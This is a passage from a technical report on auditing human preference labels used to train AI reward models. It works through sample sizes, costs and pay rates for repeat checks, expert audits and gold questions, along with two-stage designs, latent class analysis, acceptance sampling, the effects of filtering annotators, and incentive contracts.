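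More accurate expert labels would also reduce the number of pairs needed. If three experts label each pair independently and the team uses their majority choice, it needs about 134 pairs instead of 241 when p is 0.9 or 0.1, and about 2,900 instead of 5,900 when p is 0.7 or 0.3. Each pair then takes three expert labels. With an expert who always picked the response that most careful people prefer, the numbers would fall to 104 and 830.

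### Contested pairs and wavering people

A p of 0.7 can mean that 70% of careful people firmly prefer the first response and 30% firmly prefer the second, or that every careful person picks the first response 70% of the time. The audit can't distinguish these cases, because a careful annotator matches the expert on 58% of pairs in both.

The number of repeat checks needed depends heavily on whether people have firm preferences or waver. People with firm preferences always repeat their choices, so s is 100% and a single reversal proves carelessness. Nine repeats then give an 80% chance of catching the annotator who is careful 80% of the time. If everyone wavers, s is 58%, equal to the rate of agreement with the expert, and the team needs about 1,800 repeats for the same chance.

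Real pairs probably include both kinds. Many people will have a settled preference between a blunt chatbot answer and a gentle one, so repeats should work well there. The two lists of seminar tips are so similar that most people would have no firm preference, and repeating that pair would reveal little about anyone's attention. A team can't tell which kind it has from the split between annotators, so it has to measure s for the kind of pairs it plans to repeat.

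### Getting the baseline wrong

All these sample sizes hold only if the team knows how often a careful annotator would match. Liu and colleagues assume this too, treating δ as known for repeats and c̄ as known for the best agreement-based audit. If the assumed rate is wrong, a test can reliably flag the wrong people.

Suppose the team believes that s is 80% and runs 94 repeats. It will flag anyone who matches fewer than about 73% of their earlier choices. A careful annotator whose own s is 75%, perhaps because their pairs are harder, has about a one in three chance of being flagged, instead of one in twenty. More repeats make this worse. With 1,000 repeats, the threshold rises to about 78%, and the same annotator has a 98% chance of being flagged.

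An audit leaves less room for such mistakes because the gap between careful and careless annotators is smaller. If an audit covers 241 pairs and assumes that careful annotators agree with the expert 82% of the time, a careful annotator who actually agrees 80% of the time has a 21% chance of being flagged. A slight difference in taste from the expert would be enough to cause that two-point difference.

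A baseline estimated from trusted people is uncertain too. If it uses only as many repeats as the annotator's own result, the number of repeats needed for each rises from 94 to about 200. A larger baseline sample brings the number needed from the annotator back toward 94, and the team can reuse that baseline for every annotator who works on similar pairs.

### Clear-cut pairs and gold questions

Close pairs contain so little information about care that counting them equally with clearer pairs can increase the number of checks an audit needs. Suppose half the pairs in a pool have a p of 0.9 or 0.1 and the rest have a p of 0.7 or 0.3. A random audit that counts all matches equally needs about 830 pairs. If the team can identify the clearer half in advance and counts only those pairs, it needs 241 of them, which would take a random sample of about 482.

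Suppose careful annotators get 98% of gold questions right. An annotator who is careful 80% of the time and guesses the rest of the time gets 88.4% right. To detect this annotator, 36 gold questions are enough if the team flags anyone who gets three or more wrong. This figure comes from exact binomial probabilities, which are more reliable than the normal approximation for samples this small. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens to a hundred gold questions, which would therefore be enough to find this level of carelessness.

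Repeating equally clear pairs takes even fewer checks. If careful answers are right 98% of the time and slips are independent, s is about 96%. If care is drawn afresh for each answer, 20 repeats are enough, again flagging annotators with three or more mismatches. That is only 16 fewer pairs than gold questions need, but thousands fewer than audits of contested pairs need.

These small numbers depend heavily on carelessness meaning coin flips. Liu, Cai and colleagues also describe a second model, in which a less careful annotator is less sensitive to the difference between the responses. The probability of choosing the first response is

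$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\theta\,(r_1-r_2)\right)}$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the responses' true scores and θ is the level of care, from 0 for random choices to 1 for full attention. Someone with a middling θ still notices when one response is terrible, but often misses smaller differences. This seems a fair description of skimming.

Suppose a skimmer and a coin-flipper both choose the better response 82% of the time on pairs where careful people choose it 90% of the time. On gold questions that careful people get right 99% of the time, the coin-flipper scores 89% and the skimmer 96%, so it takes 27 questions to catch the coin-flipper and 136 to catch the skimmer. Questions that about 92% of careful people would answer the same way are the most useful for detecting a slight loss of sensitivity. A gold set that contains only the most obvious pairs may let skimmers through, so it should include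 some that are clear only after a proper reading.

### Carelessness and error against a standard

Liu and colleagues find that repeats are better for estimating η, but this does not show that repeats are better for measuring how many labels are wrong by a domain standard. In their model a careful label can't be wrong, because p is defined by what careful people choose. If 80% of careful annotators believe a false claim about chemistry, p favours the response that contains it, and their labels count as good in the model.

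Suppose one annotator gets 5% of chemistry pairs wrong and another gets 20% wrong, both because of firmly held misconceptions. Each would repeat their original labels, so repeat checks can't tell them apart, however many we run. An expert who is wrong on 5% of pairs, independently of the annotators, would disagree with the first on 9.5% of pairs and with the second on 23%. About 40 audited pairs would be enough to tell them apart, by the same normal approximation as before.

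## What does each check cost, and when does it pay to use both?

The team pays an ordinary annotator for each repeated pair and an expert for each audited pair, so the price per pair differs. The total cost of a check is the number of pairs times the price per pair, plus fixed costs such as finding an expert. Liu and colleagues list saving money and expert time as one reason to prefer repeats, and current pay rates suggest that the saving is usually large.

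### What a team pays for

A repeat costs as much as any other label but adds no new pair to the dataset. For an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week, 94 repeats take up about 9% of the week's work, and 330 about a third. Some teams can use the second label in training, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded all 75 of its repeats from training.

Repeats also take time. With a two-week gap, the same annotator produces another 2,000 labels before the team knows whether the first ones were careless. If the annotator leaves during the gap, the team can't use repeats to check the labels it has already paid for, but an expert can still audit them months later.

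An audit mainly takes expert time, including time for adjudication. If a careful annotator and an expert disagree on 18% of 241 pairs, a second expert has about 43 pairs to review, which adds 18% to the number of expert labels. Measuring the expert's own error rate takes more double labelling, but the team can use the result for every annotator. For repeat checks, the team would instead measure how often careful people agree with themselves.

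Experts may also be hard to find. The chief executive of Mercor, which supplies experts to AI companies, says demand is three to four times what his company can deliver, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish news article in Dagens PS. He has an interest in making his experts sound scarce, but any shortage would delay audits. Periodic reviews can also be slow to catch careless work. An annotator who becomes careless just after a monthly review gives about 4,000 labels before the next one. If a fifth of those are coin flips, about 400 are wrong.

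### Pay rates in 2026

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid its participants $14 an hour. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a British worker who started at $15 an hour and did 12 unpaid hours of training for every 36 paid hours. At that rate, a team that also paid for training would spend $20 per hour of labelling. Rates can be much lower elsewhere. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports that Scale AI's platform Outlier offers up to $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines.

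The same platform advertises up to $180 an hour to American doctors who evaluate AI answers, but Outlier's own job terms for medical experts start from $39. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* listed advertised rates of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Those rates are above Mercor's average, which the company gave as about $105 an hour in Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟* (September 2026). The same article reports about $50 an hour for some general tasks.

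Simple tasks pay $12 to $25 an hour and licensed professionals earn $75 to $200, according to Mercor's summary of pay data from job sites, which Dagens PS reproduces. An hour of expert time therefore costs 3 to 17 times as much as an hour of simple work, or about 7 times as much at the midpoints of the two ranges.

The price of a label also depends on how long it takes. An expert who earns five times as much per hour and spends four times as long on each pair costs 20 times as much per label. That could easily happen with long technical answers, since the expert comparisons in *GDPval* took over an hour each. An expert label costs about the same as an ordinary one if the expert is a senior annotator on similar pay, or if the ordinary annotators are also experts. The second case is becoming more common. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, where *Memory-Aware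 Reward Modeling* recruited its participants.

Clients pay more than these rates because the platforms take a share. According to Dagens PS, Mercor's gross revenue passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June, and Mercor says it pays out over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. If both figures describe the same period, clients pay roughly $1.35 for every dollar experts receive. If platforms take a similar margin on ordinary labels, the ratio between expert and ordinary prices stays the same.

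### What the sample sizes cost

Let k be the price of an expert label divided by the price of an ordinary one. Then

$$\frac{\text{cost of audit}}{\text{cost of repeats}} = \frac{k \times \text{audited pairs}}{\text{repeated pairs}}$$

According to the earlier calculations, catching an annotator who chooses at random on a fifth of pairs takes either 94 repeats or 241 audited pairs. The number of repeats rises to 330 if careful people match their own earlier choices only 68% of the time instead of 80%.

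| Pairs compared | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 audits, 94 repeats | 2.6 | 13 | 51 |
| 241 audits, 330 repeats | 0.7 | 3.7 | 15 |
| 1,060 audits, 330 repeats | 3.2 | 16 | 64 |

In the second row, audits are cheaper if an expert label costs less than about 1.4 ordinary labels. But this row favors audits, and it is realistic only if the team audits clearer pairs than it repeats. If careful people match their own earlier choices on only 68% of pairs, an expert who has the same preferences and is equally inconsistent would also match their choices on 68%. The audit would then need about 1,060 pairs, as in the third row. Even with an expert who always picked the response that the annotator usually prefers, the audit would need about 290 pairs.

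An annotator who labels 1,000 pairs in a 40-hour week spends 2.4 minutes on each. At $14 an hour, a label costs 56 cents and 94 repeats cost $53. An expert who works at the same speed and is paid $105 an hour costs $4.20 per label, so 241 audits cost about $1,010, nearly twice the annotator's weekly pay.

Having the expert label all 1,000 pairs would cost $4,200, compared with about $1,570 for the annotator and the audit together. At these prices, Liu and colleagues go too far in arguing that a company with the budget for weekly audits on this scale could have the experts label the data instead. They also call such audits infeasible. The team could spread the 241 audits over three months, which would lower the audit cost to about $78 a week, but a careless annotator might then work for most of a quarter before the team had enough evidence to act.

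### Repeats for everyone, extra audits for some

Repeats are a cheap way to find careless annotators, but they miss those who are consistently wrong. A team can check for both by giving everyone repeats and a small random audit, then auditing more labels from anyone flagged by the repeats.

Suppose 50 annotators have given 1,000 labels each, and ten of them choose at random on a fifth of pairs. In the first stage, each annotator repeats 94 pairs after two weeks. During those two weeks, an expert labels 20 random pairs from each annotator without seeing their choices. If the repeat check has the error rates assumed earlier, it flags about eight of the ten careless annotators and two of the 40 careful ones. In the second stage, the expert labels 80 more random pairs from each of the ten flagged annotators, to estimate how often they are wrong and find out why.

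The expert labels 1,800 pairs in total, instead of the 12,050 needed to audit 241 pairs from everyone. The next table gives the costs, measured in ordinary labels and excluding adjudication.

| Design for 50 annotators | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats only | 4,700 | 4,700 | 4,700 |
| Two stages | 6,500 | 13,700 | 40,700 |
| 241 audits each | 12,050 | 60,250 | 241,000 |

With k at 5, the two-stage design adds 27% to the cost of the 50,000 labels, while the full audit would cost more than the labels themselves. With k at 20, even the two-stage design adds 81%. The team could then cut the random audit to five pairs per person, lowering the total to 25,700. The team could still estimate the overall disagreement rate with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, but it would learn very little about any individual whom the repeats hadn't flagged.

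Twenty pairs per person aren't many either. Of the two annotators with misconceptions about chemistry, the expert would dispute 9.5% of the first one's labels and 23% of the second's. If the team investigates anyone with five or more mismatches in 20, it will investigate the first about 4% of the time and the second about half the time. A fresh sample the next month brings the total to the 40 or so pairs needed to tell them apart. Repeats would never do so, so the random audit is worth paying for if the work requires knowledge that annotators may lack without realising it.

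### Keeping the overall rate unbiased

The two-stage design needs weighting, like an audit that includes every flagged label, because the expert has checked 100 labels from each flagged annotator and only 20 from each of the others. Suppose the expert disagrees with 230 of the 1,000 audited labels from flagged annotators (23%) and 80 of the 800 from the others (10%). Pooling them gives 310 mismatches in 1,800, or 17.2%, which overstates the overall mismatch rate.

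To correct this, the team weights each audited label by the number of labels it represents, which is the annotator's total divided by the number audited. A flagged annotator's audited label represents 1,000/100, or 10 labels, and any other annotator's represents 1,000/20, or 50. The estimated number of mismatches in the whole dataset is

$$10 \times 230 + 50 \times 80 = 6{,}300$$

which is 12.6% of 50,000. The same rule works when annotators have produced different numbers of labels.

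The extra 800 audits reduce the margin of error for this overall rate only from about 2.0 percentage points to 1.7, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 40 annotators with 20 audited labels each. A team that mainly wants a more precise overall rate should spend the money on auditing more of those annotators' labels instead.

The weights are valid because the expert's first 20 verdicts don't affect who gets extra audits. If the team also gives extra audits to people who do badly in the random audit, the weighted rate will tend to be too low. For example, an annotator with a true disagreement rate of 23% might get 80 more audits only if the first 20 contain at least five mismatches. The extra labels then pull the estimate back toward 23% when the first sample is too high, but nothing corrects it when the first sample is too low, so the estimate averages about 20%. The simplest solution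 is to calculate the overall rate from everyone's first 20 audited labels and use the extra ones only to judge individuals.

### Estimating both error rates from one audit

Separating the annotator's mistakes from the expert's normally takes more expert labels. Census statisticians had a similar problem. Biemer and Woltman judged it impractical to pay for separate test-retest and gold-standard reinterviews, so they used latent class analysis to estimate the errors in both the original interview and a single reinterview. The method treats the true answer as unobserved and estimates how often each source is wrong from how the two agree and disagree.

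For preference labels, suppose that each pair sets a new model's response against an old model's, and that one of them is better by the guidelines. Let π be the share of pairs in which the new response is better. The annotator, A, misses a better new response at a rate $m_A$ and wrongly chooses a worse one at a rate $w_A$. The expert, E, has the corresponding rates $m_E$ and $w_E$. If the two make their mistakes independently, the share of pairs on which both choose the new response is

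$$\pi(1-m_A)(1-m_E) + (1-\pi)\,w_A\,w_E$$

The other three combinations of choices have similar formulas. But the four shares must add up to 100%, so the audit gives only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

Biemer and Woltman avoid this problem with a method that Hui and Walter proposed in 1980. They split the data into two groups with different true rates and assume that each source has the same error rates in both. For the preference labels, the groups might be coding prompts and general prompts. There are now six independent numbers and six unknowns, which are the two values of π and the four shared error rates.

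In this invented example, the new model's response is better on 80% of coding pairs and 40% of general pairs. The annotator rejects the new response in 10% of the pairs where it is better and chooses it in 20% of the pairs where it is worse. The expert makes each of these errors 5% of the time.

| Who chose the new response | Coding | General |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 68.6% | 34.8% |
| Annotator only | 7.4% | 13.2% |
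| Expert only | 8.4% | 6.2% |
| Neither | 15.6% | 45.8% |

Labeling mistakes make the two groups look more alike than they are. The true gap between them is 40 points, but it is 36 points in the expert's labels (77% against 41%) and 28 in the annotator's (76% against 48%). More accurate labels shrink the gap less, so comparing the two gaps shows how accurate the two people are relative to each other. The method estimates their absolute accuracy from how much more often they agree than they would by chance, given their separate totals. For coding, two people with the same totals but unrelated choices would both choose the new response on 58.5% of pairs, compared with the actual 68.6%. If we also assume that both people are right more often than wrong, only one solution fits all six numbers. It recovers the true error rates exactly, which are 14% of labels for the annotator and 5% for the expert,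 averaged over the two groups. A team that assumed the expert was always right would have estimated the annotator's error rate at 17.6%.

Real samples are noisier. For example, the first-stage audit of 50 annotators supplies 1,000 pairs, perhaps 500 in each group, so the 28-point gap alone would have a margin of error of about 6 points. The method is therefore better for estimating the whole workforce's average error rate than each person's rate. Both groups should have the same mix of annotators.

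The groups must also have different true rates. If the team records choices as "left" or "right" and assigns the sides at random, the left-hand response is better on about half the pairs in every group, so the method fails. Recording which model's response was chosen avoids this, as long as the new model does better on some kinds of prompts than on others.

But groups with different true rates often differ in difficulty too. Suppose the annotator finds general prompts harder, and both error rates rise by 10 points on them. The two-group method would then estimate that the expert chooses the new response in 16% of the cases where it is worse, three times the true rate. The data would not reveal this error, because a model with six unknowns can fit six numbers perfectly even when its assumptions are false.

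With a third group, there are nine numbers for seven unknowns, so the team can at least check how well the model fits. In their study of the census race question, Biemer and Woltman divided people into six groups by place (three places) and Hispanic or non-Hispanic origin, and let error rates differ by origin. A standard test rejected their model, but with over 40,000 people, the test would have detected even trivial flaws. They accepted the model because it misclassified less than 0.4% of the observations.

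Even with more groups, if the annotator and the expert share a bad habit, latent class analysis will treat some of their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Having a second expert label some of the same pairs has the same weakness, but it doesn't require error rates to be equal across groups. When k is 5, 200 labels from a second expert cost as much as 1,000 ordinary labels. That is probably worth paying if the team has only two groups to compare. With several well-matched groups, latent class analysis is a useful check that requires no more labels.

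## How should the measured rate decide what happens to annotators and batches?

After a check, a team can accept the labels, have someone relabel them, retrain the annotator, rewrite the guidelines, withhold a bonus or remove the annotator. One rate is rarely enough to choose among these actions. A 23% audit disagreement rate (D) may come from an annotator who guesses, has a firm misconception or has different taste from the expert. The self-disagreement rate (d) helps distinguish guessing from the other two causes.

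### Reading the two rates together

A rate is high if it is well above the rate for careful annotators on the same kind of pairs. For example, if careful annotators match their own earlier choices on 80% of pairs and the expert's choices on 82%, the baselines are d = 20% and D = 18%.

Liu and colleagues use two thresholds for the care rate, such as a target of 95% and a penalty threshold of 80%. If an annotator's care is independent each time, these thresholds correspond to d values of about 23% and 31% with the baselines above. An annotator who falls between the two thresholds needs more repeats before anyone decides on a penalty.

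| d | D | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Ordinary careful work | Accept the labels |
| High | High | Carelessness or hard pairs | Test the annotator on clear pairs, then relabel the batch or change the task |
| Normal or low | High | A stable standard that differs from the expert's | Read the mismatches, then retrain the annotator, rewrite the guidelines or keep the labels |
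| High | Normal | Carelessness that a small audit missed, or a change between the two rounds | Collect more of both checks |

If both rates are high, gold questions can help identify the cause. An annotator who gets many of them wrong is probably careless, so the team should relabel the recent work and warn the annotator, or remove them if it happens again. If the annotator does well on the gold questions, the pairs may have been hard. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend letting people answer "unsure" without a penalty, and replacing broad criteria such as helpfulness with specific ones such as accuracy and completeness.

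If only D is high, someone should go through the mismatched pairs with the annotator. If the guidelines give a clear answer, the annotator needs retraining, and the team can relabel only the affected pairs, such as those in which the annotator chose a much longer response. If the guidelines don't address length, the team should rewrite them if length matters to the project; otherwise, the labels are fine.

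A stable pattern can also come from someone who isn't reading. *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a dataset about the intentions of online shoppers, excluded workers who kept choosing the same option. The five workers it lists each chose one of the four options 65% to 72% of the time. That is suspicious only if the option was right much less often, so the team should compare each worker with others who answered the same questions. In preference labelling, the team can look at pairs in which the longer response is mostly padding. An annotator who likes detail will usually reject the padding, but one who automatically picks the longer response won't.

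The team should also check whether a high rate comes from the annotator or the batch. If the expert disagrees with nearly everyone on one batch, retraining one annotator won't help. Ghafouri and colleagues modelled how inconsistent annotators were about different kinds of harm in the PluriHarms ratings. Of the variation that traits such as age and politics did not explain, differences between annotators made up only about 11%, while differences between kinds of harm made up about half. Removing annotators would therefore have left most of that inconsistency in place.

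If D, the rate of disagreement with the expert, is less than half of d, the rate at which repeat answers differ, the checks themselves may be faulty. Suppose an annotator picks the first response in a pair with probability a. Two independent answers differ with probability 2a(1 − a). Whichever response the expert chooses, the annotator disagrees with a probability of at least the smaller of a and 1 − a. That is never less than a(1 − a), which is half the chance that the two answers differ. If large samples give a d of 30% and a D of 10%, the expert may have seen the annotator's choices, the repeated pairs may have been harder than the audited ones, or the guidelines may have changed between rounds. The team should find out which of these happened before it acts against anyone.

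### A pass rule based on 20 labels

Suppose an expert audits 20 random labels from each annotator's monthly batch, and the team accepts the batch if at most two are wrong. If the annotator's error rate is e, the batch passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{20}{k}e^k(1-e)^{20-k}$$

With an error rate of 5%, the sample contains no errors 36% of the time, one error 38% of the time and two errors 19% of the time, so the batch passes 92% of the time. The next table compares this rule with a larger audit that allows five errors in 60 labels.

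| Error rate | Passes with at most 2 errors in 20 | Passes with at most 5 errors in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 92% |
| 10% | 68% | 44% |
| 15% | 40% | 10% |
| 30% | 4% | under 0.1% |

The 20-label rule catches very bad batches but lets through many mediocre ones. It also flags some good annotators. Among 100 people with an error rate of 5%, an average of seven or eight will fail each month through bad luck. Over a year, each of the 100 has a 61% chance of failing at least once, so a team that removed people after one failure would lose most of its good annotators.

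A second audit solves most of this problem. Suppose 90 annotators have a 5% error rate and ten have a 30% error rate. About 16 people fail the first audit, and seven of them are good annotators. If the expert audits 20 fresh labels from everyone who failed, about nine of the ten bad annotators will fail both audits, compared with an average of 0.5 of the 90 good ones. The first failure justifies holding back the batch, but the team should wait for a second before removing the annotator.

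The rule must count errors, not mismatches with the expert. If careful people differ from the expert on 18% of pairs, an annotator who is never careless will differ on three or more of 20 pairs about 73% of the time. The team therefore needs to adjudicate the mismatches before applying the rule.

Rules of this kind come from acceptance sampling, a method that factories use to inspect batches of goods. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) proposes it as an alternative to estimating the error rate, and shows that it can cut the required sample by up to 50% with the same statistical guarantees. It can use fewer labels because the team only needs to know whether a batch is good enough. The expert can also stop at the third error, which takes about ten labels on average when 30% are wrong. However, error rates calculated from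 audits that stopped early tend to be too high, so the team shouldn't use them to estimate the overall error rate.

Acceptance sampling also limits how many errors remain in the whole dataset, if experts relabel every failed batch perfectly. Batches with an error rate of 5% mostly pass, leaving about 4.6% of labels wrong on average. Batches with an error rate of 30% nearly always fail and get relabelled, leaving about 1% wrong. The most errors remain when the error rate is about 11%, because batches still pass often, leaving just under 7% wrong. The average can't exceed that however bad the incoming work is, but the team may have to pay for a lot of relabelling.

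Few published datasets report an error rate that a team could use as a standard. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that only 18% of publications with human annotation reported one. Among those, the median rate was 6% and the median sample was 200 items, and no publication justified its sample size statistically. The datasets without a reported rate may be worse. A team that wants to show that its error rate is about 6% needs to check far more than 20 labels, because a sample of 20 from a batch with 14% errors will contain no errors about one time in twenty.

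### What filtering out annotators does

Removing annotators can change what a dataset says people prefer. In PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied within one kind of harm, relative to that person's scores overall. They report that removing the more inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful, and across all annotators, inconsistency correlated with the average harm score at −0.65.

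The simulation's details make the 18.6% harder to interpret. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 out of 100 as the threshold for harm. Compared with draws from all annotators, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when the five came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. Seventeen flips would be about 18.6% of 91 prompts, while the combined 28 would be about 18.6% of 150. If the 18.6% is based on the combined count, it includes flips caused by removing the more consistent annotators. Removing half the annotators at random would also flip some close verdicts, and the researchers don't report how many.

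Even if the 18.6% figure is accurate, it doesn't show that the filtered labels are better. The prompts have no agreed right answers, so a flipped verdict could be a correction or a new mistake. Consistent annotators also tended to be stricter, so filtering for consistency gives strict judgments more weight, whether or not the lenient annotators were careless.

The measure may also penalise annotators for distinguishing between prompts on the same topic. Suppose one annotator gives 100 to every prompt about weapons, while another gives 20 to a question about storing a gun safely and 95 to a request for help building one. The second annotator looks less consistent because their scores vary more within the topic, even though they read the prompts more closely.

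Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether such filtering improves a reward model. They also found a gradual spread from more to less consistent annotators, so any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary. They recommend that people review flagged annotators' work before excluding anyone. A fairer test of the filter would have a careful panel judge the flipped prompts by written guidelines, without knowing which group gave which verdict.

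Filters that look for unusual labels have a similar weakness. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found that when most of the tested methods removed more annotators, they reduced the variety of opinions but didn't identify spammers any better. The methods worked best when they removed very few people. Most spammers' labels had much the same overall distribution as good annotators' labels, and the few spammers the methods could reliably identify tended to follow a fixed pattern.

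A team may not notice the damage, because removing annotators who disagree automatically raises the agreement rate. Suppose 50 equally careful annotators each differ from the expert on 18% of pairs, and the expert audits 20 labels from each. If the team removes the ten with the most mismatches, the measured D of the other 40 is about 15%, although they are no better than the ten who were removed. A fresh audit of the 40 would give about 18% again. If the ten really had different tastes, the improvement would last, but the dataset would have lost their views. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) calls this manufactured consensus and argues that it tends to silence minority groups in judgments such as whether a comment is toxic.

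### A screening rule that flagged nobody

A study of car advertisements shows how a cautious removal rule can fail for lack of data. In *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) had university students match phrases in adverts to features in the manufacturer's catalogue, choosing from about 16 candidates for each phrase. The researchers then had an AI model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, redo all 5,440 records, and scored each of the 44 annotator identities against the model and, where possible, against other students.

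Before screening, the researchers had registered a rule that would flag an identity only if it did poorly when compared with both the AI and other people. This protects annotators who disagree with the AI but agree with other people. But only 108 tasks had labels from more than one person. These tasks produced 118 pairs of answers across 40 identities, or about six comparisons each, and the rule flagged nobody.

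The researchers instead removed the two identities that clearly agreed poorly with the AI. One was a pilot session with six records and a kappa of 0.03, and the other was an annotator with 24 records and a kappa of 0.23. For comparison, kappa between students was 0.64. They reviewed every affected record by hand and concluded that the annotators behind both identities had misunderstood the task. In one case, "Alarm" was linked to a power socket and a leather-trimmed steering wheel.

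The team replaced the 30 records with the AI's answers, and kappa between the human labels and the AI rose from 0.687 to 0.693. Removing the people who agreed least with the AI was bound to raise kappa, so the increase isn't evidence of better data. Agreement between students did not change, but 30 records were too few to affect it much. The manual review is much better evidence, because labeling a steering wheel as an alarm is clearly an error.

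The removals departed from the registered rule, but Ventirozos and colleagues reported this and examined every record. A team could avoid the problem by planning enough shared tasks for the rule to work. It should also be more reluctant to fall back on an AI reference for preference labels. The catalogue usually settles which car feature a phrase means, but there is no such reference for whether a blunt answer is better than a gentle one, so a low kappa with the AI might only mean that the annotator has different preferences.

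### Paying for measured care

A team can pay annotators more when their labels do well in checks, instead of removing careless ones. Liu and colleagues analyse this as a contract between a company and an annotator. The company announces how pay will depend on the results of checking n pairs, and the annotator then decides how much care to take. More care takes more effort, and the company can't observe that effort directly.

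Under a binary contract, the annotator gets a base wage plus a fixed bonus for passing a test, such as matching at least 75 of 94 earlier choices. Under a linear contract, pay rises steadily with the share of matches. Liu and colleagues compare both with an ideal in which the company can see exactly how careful the annotator is. The company's payoff is the value of the labels minus the annotator's pay. The gap between a contract and the ideal is the payoff the company loses by having only n checks to go on.

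The gap exists because careful people can be unlucky, and most want extra pay to take that risk. Suppose going from 90% care to 100% takes effort that an annotator values at $30 a week, and fully careful people repeat 80% of their choices. By the paper's formula, the extra care raises the expected match rate from 77% to 80%, so pay must rise by at least $10 per percentage point to cover the effort. With 94 repeats, the match rate has a standard deviation of about four points, so even a fully careful person's weekly pay would vary by about $41 either way. With 376 repeats, the variation halves to about $21. The extra pay people want for a small risk is roughly proportional to the square of the variation, so it falls to a quarter.

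Liu and colleagues prove that, for large n, the gaps are proportional to

$$\text{linear: } \frac{1}{I\,n}, \qquad \text{binary: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n\log n}}$$

where I is the Fisher information from each checked pair. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the linear gap to 25% of its former size, but the binary gap only to about 44%. No contract of any kind can close the gap at a faster rate than the linear one. A more informative check also helps more under a linear contract, where doubling I halves the gap. Under a binary contract, it reduces the gap by only about 30%. But these results describe how the gaps shrink, not how large they are, so they don't tell a team with 20 checks which contract is better.

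The binary contract improves more slowly because annotators respond to the threshold. In their paper on gold questions, Liu, Cai and colleagues explain that with more checks, anyone well above the threshold is almost certain to get the bonus, so they can save effort by easing off until there is a real risk of failing. If annotators could choose only among a few fixed levels of care, the gap would shrink exponentially with n, as earlier work by Frick, Iijima and Ishii showed. Liu and colleagues argue that real people can ease off gradually, which seems right.

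A suitable linear contract closes the gap completely for an annotator who cares only about average pay, no matter how few pairs the company checks. But the contract may require large swings in pay, which would matter to most people who depend on the income.

The evidence for these contracts is theoretical. Liu and colleagues simulated them with assumed values for effort, money and data quality, and did not pay any annotators. In the simulations, linear contracts closed the gap faster than binary ones, and repeats generally did better than audits. But the model assumes that annotators who take less care choose at random. In practice, a bonus for consistent repeats also rewards someone who always picks the longer response, and a bonus for matching the expert rewards guessing the expert's taste. Gold questions are a safer basis for pay because careful people agree on the answers.

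AI assistance weakens the incentive to be careful. If a chatbot suggests the right answer on 98% of tasks, checking every suggestion improves only 2% of the answers, so paying for correct work gives annotators little reason to check. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes inserting "sentinel" tasks at random and paying a bonus for each one the annotator gets right. The sentinels can be earlier tasks where people corrected an AI mistake. In the paper's model, a suitable bonus ensures a minimum level of effort on every task, but only if annotators can't recognise the sentinels. For preference labels, the pairs suggested earlier for detecting copied chatbot answers could serve as sentinels.

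A bonus should come on top of a fair base wage. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a paper on paying participants in studies of AI-assisted decisions, recommends piloting a bonus scheme and asking people whether it seems fair. If the 20-label rule decided a monthly bonus, an annotator with a 5% error rate would lose it about once every 13 months through bad luck, while one with a 15% error rate would still receive it 40% of the time. A pilot could show whether annotators accept those odds.

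## How should the measured rate change the training data and method?

Removing annotators or changing their pay improves future labels, but the team still has to decide how to train on the labels it already has. Some training methods take the error rate e, the share of wrong labels, as an input. Researchers call it the flip rate because these methods treat a wrong label as the right choice reversed. Neither check measures this rate directly.

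### Converting the measured rate

A team that uses d or D as the flip rate will usually overcorrect, because d includes errors from both rounds and changed answers from careful people, and D includes the expert's mistakes. The table applies the earlier formulas to one example of each.

| Measured rate | Assumption | Flip rate (e) |
|---|---|---|
| d = 18% | Careful people always repeat their choices | 10% |
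| d = 18% | Careful people repeat 90% of their choices | 5% |
| d = 18% | Careful people repeat 82% of their choices | 0% |
| D = 23% | The expert is never wrong | 23% |
| D = 23% | The expert is wrong on 10% of pairs | 16% |
| D = 23% | The expert is wrong on 16% of pairs | 10% |

For the second and third rows, the flip rate is half the careless rate.

Sampling error widens the range further. For 18 reversals in 100 repeats, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 12% to 27%, which gives a flip rate between 6% and 16% even under the first assumption. The team can train with a low, a middle and a high flip rate, then compare the results on held-out pairs. Audited pairs that a second expert has adjudicated are good for this comparison.

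The rate must also describe the labels used in training. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a pool of annotators behaves like one annotator whose reliability is the average of theirs, weighted by how many labels each person gave. If half the labels come from someone with a 5% error rate and half from someone with a 14% error rate, the pool's error rate is 9.5%. Training on the majority choice of three independent annotators who are each wrong 10% of the time lowers the error rate to 2.8%.

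### Three ways to use a flip rate

Let p be the probability that a careful person prefers response A to response B. If random flips reverse a share e of the labels, then

$$P(\text{label favours A}) = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

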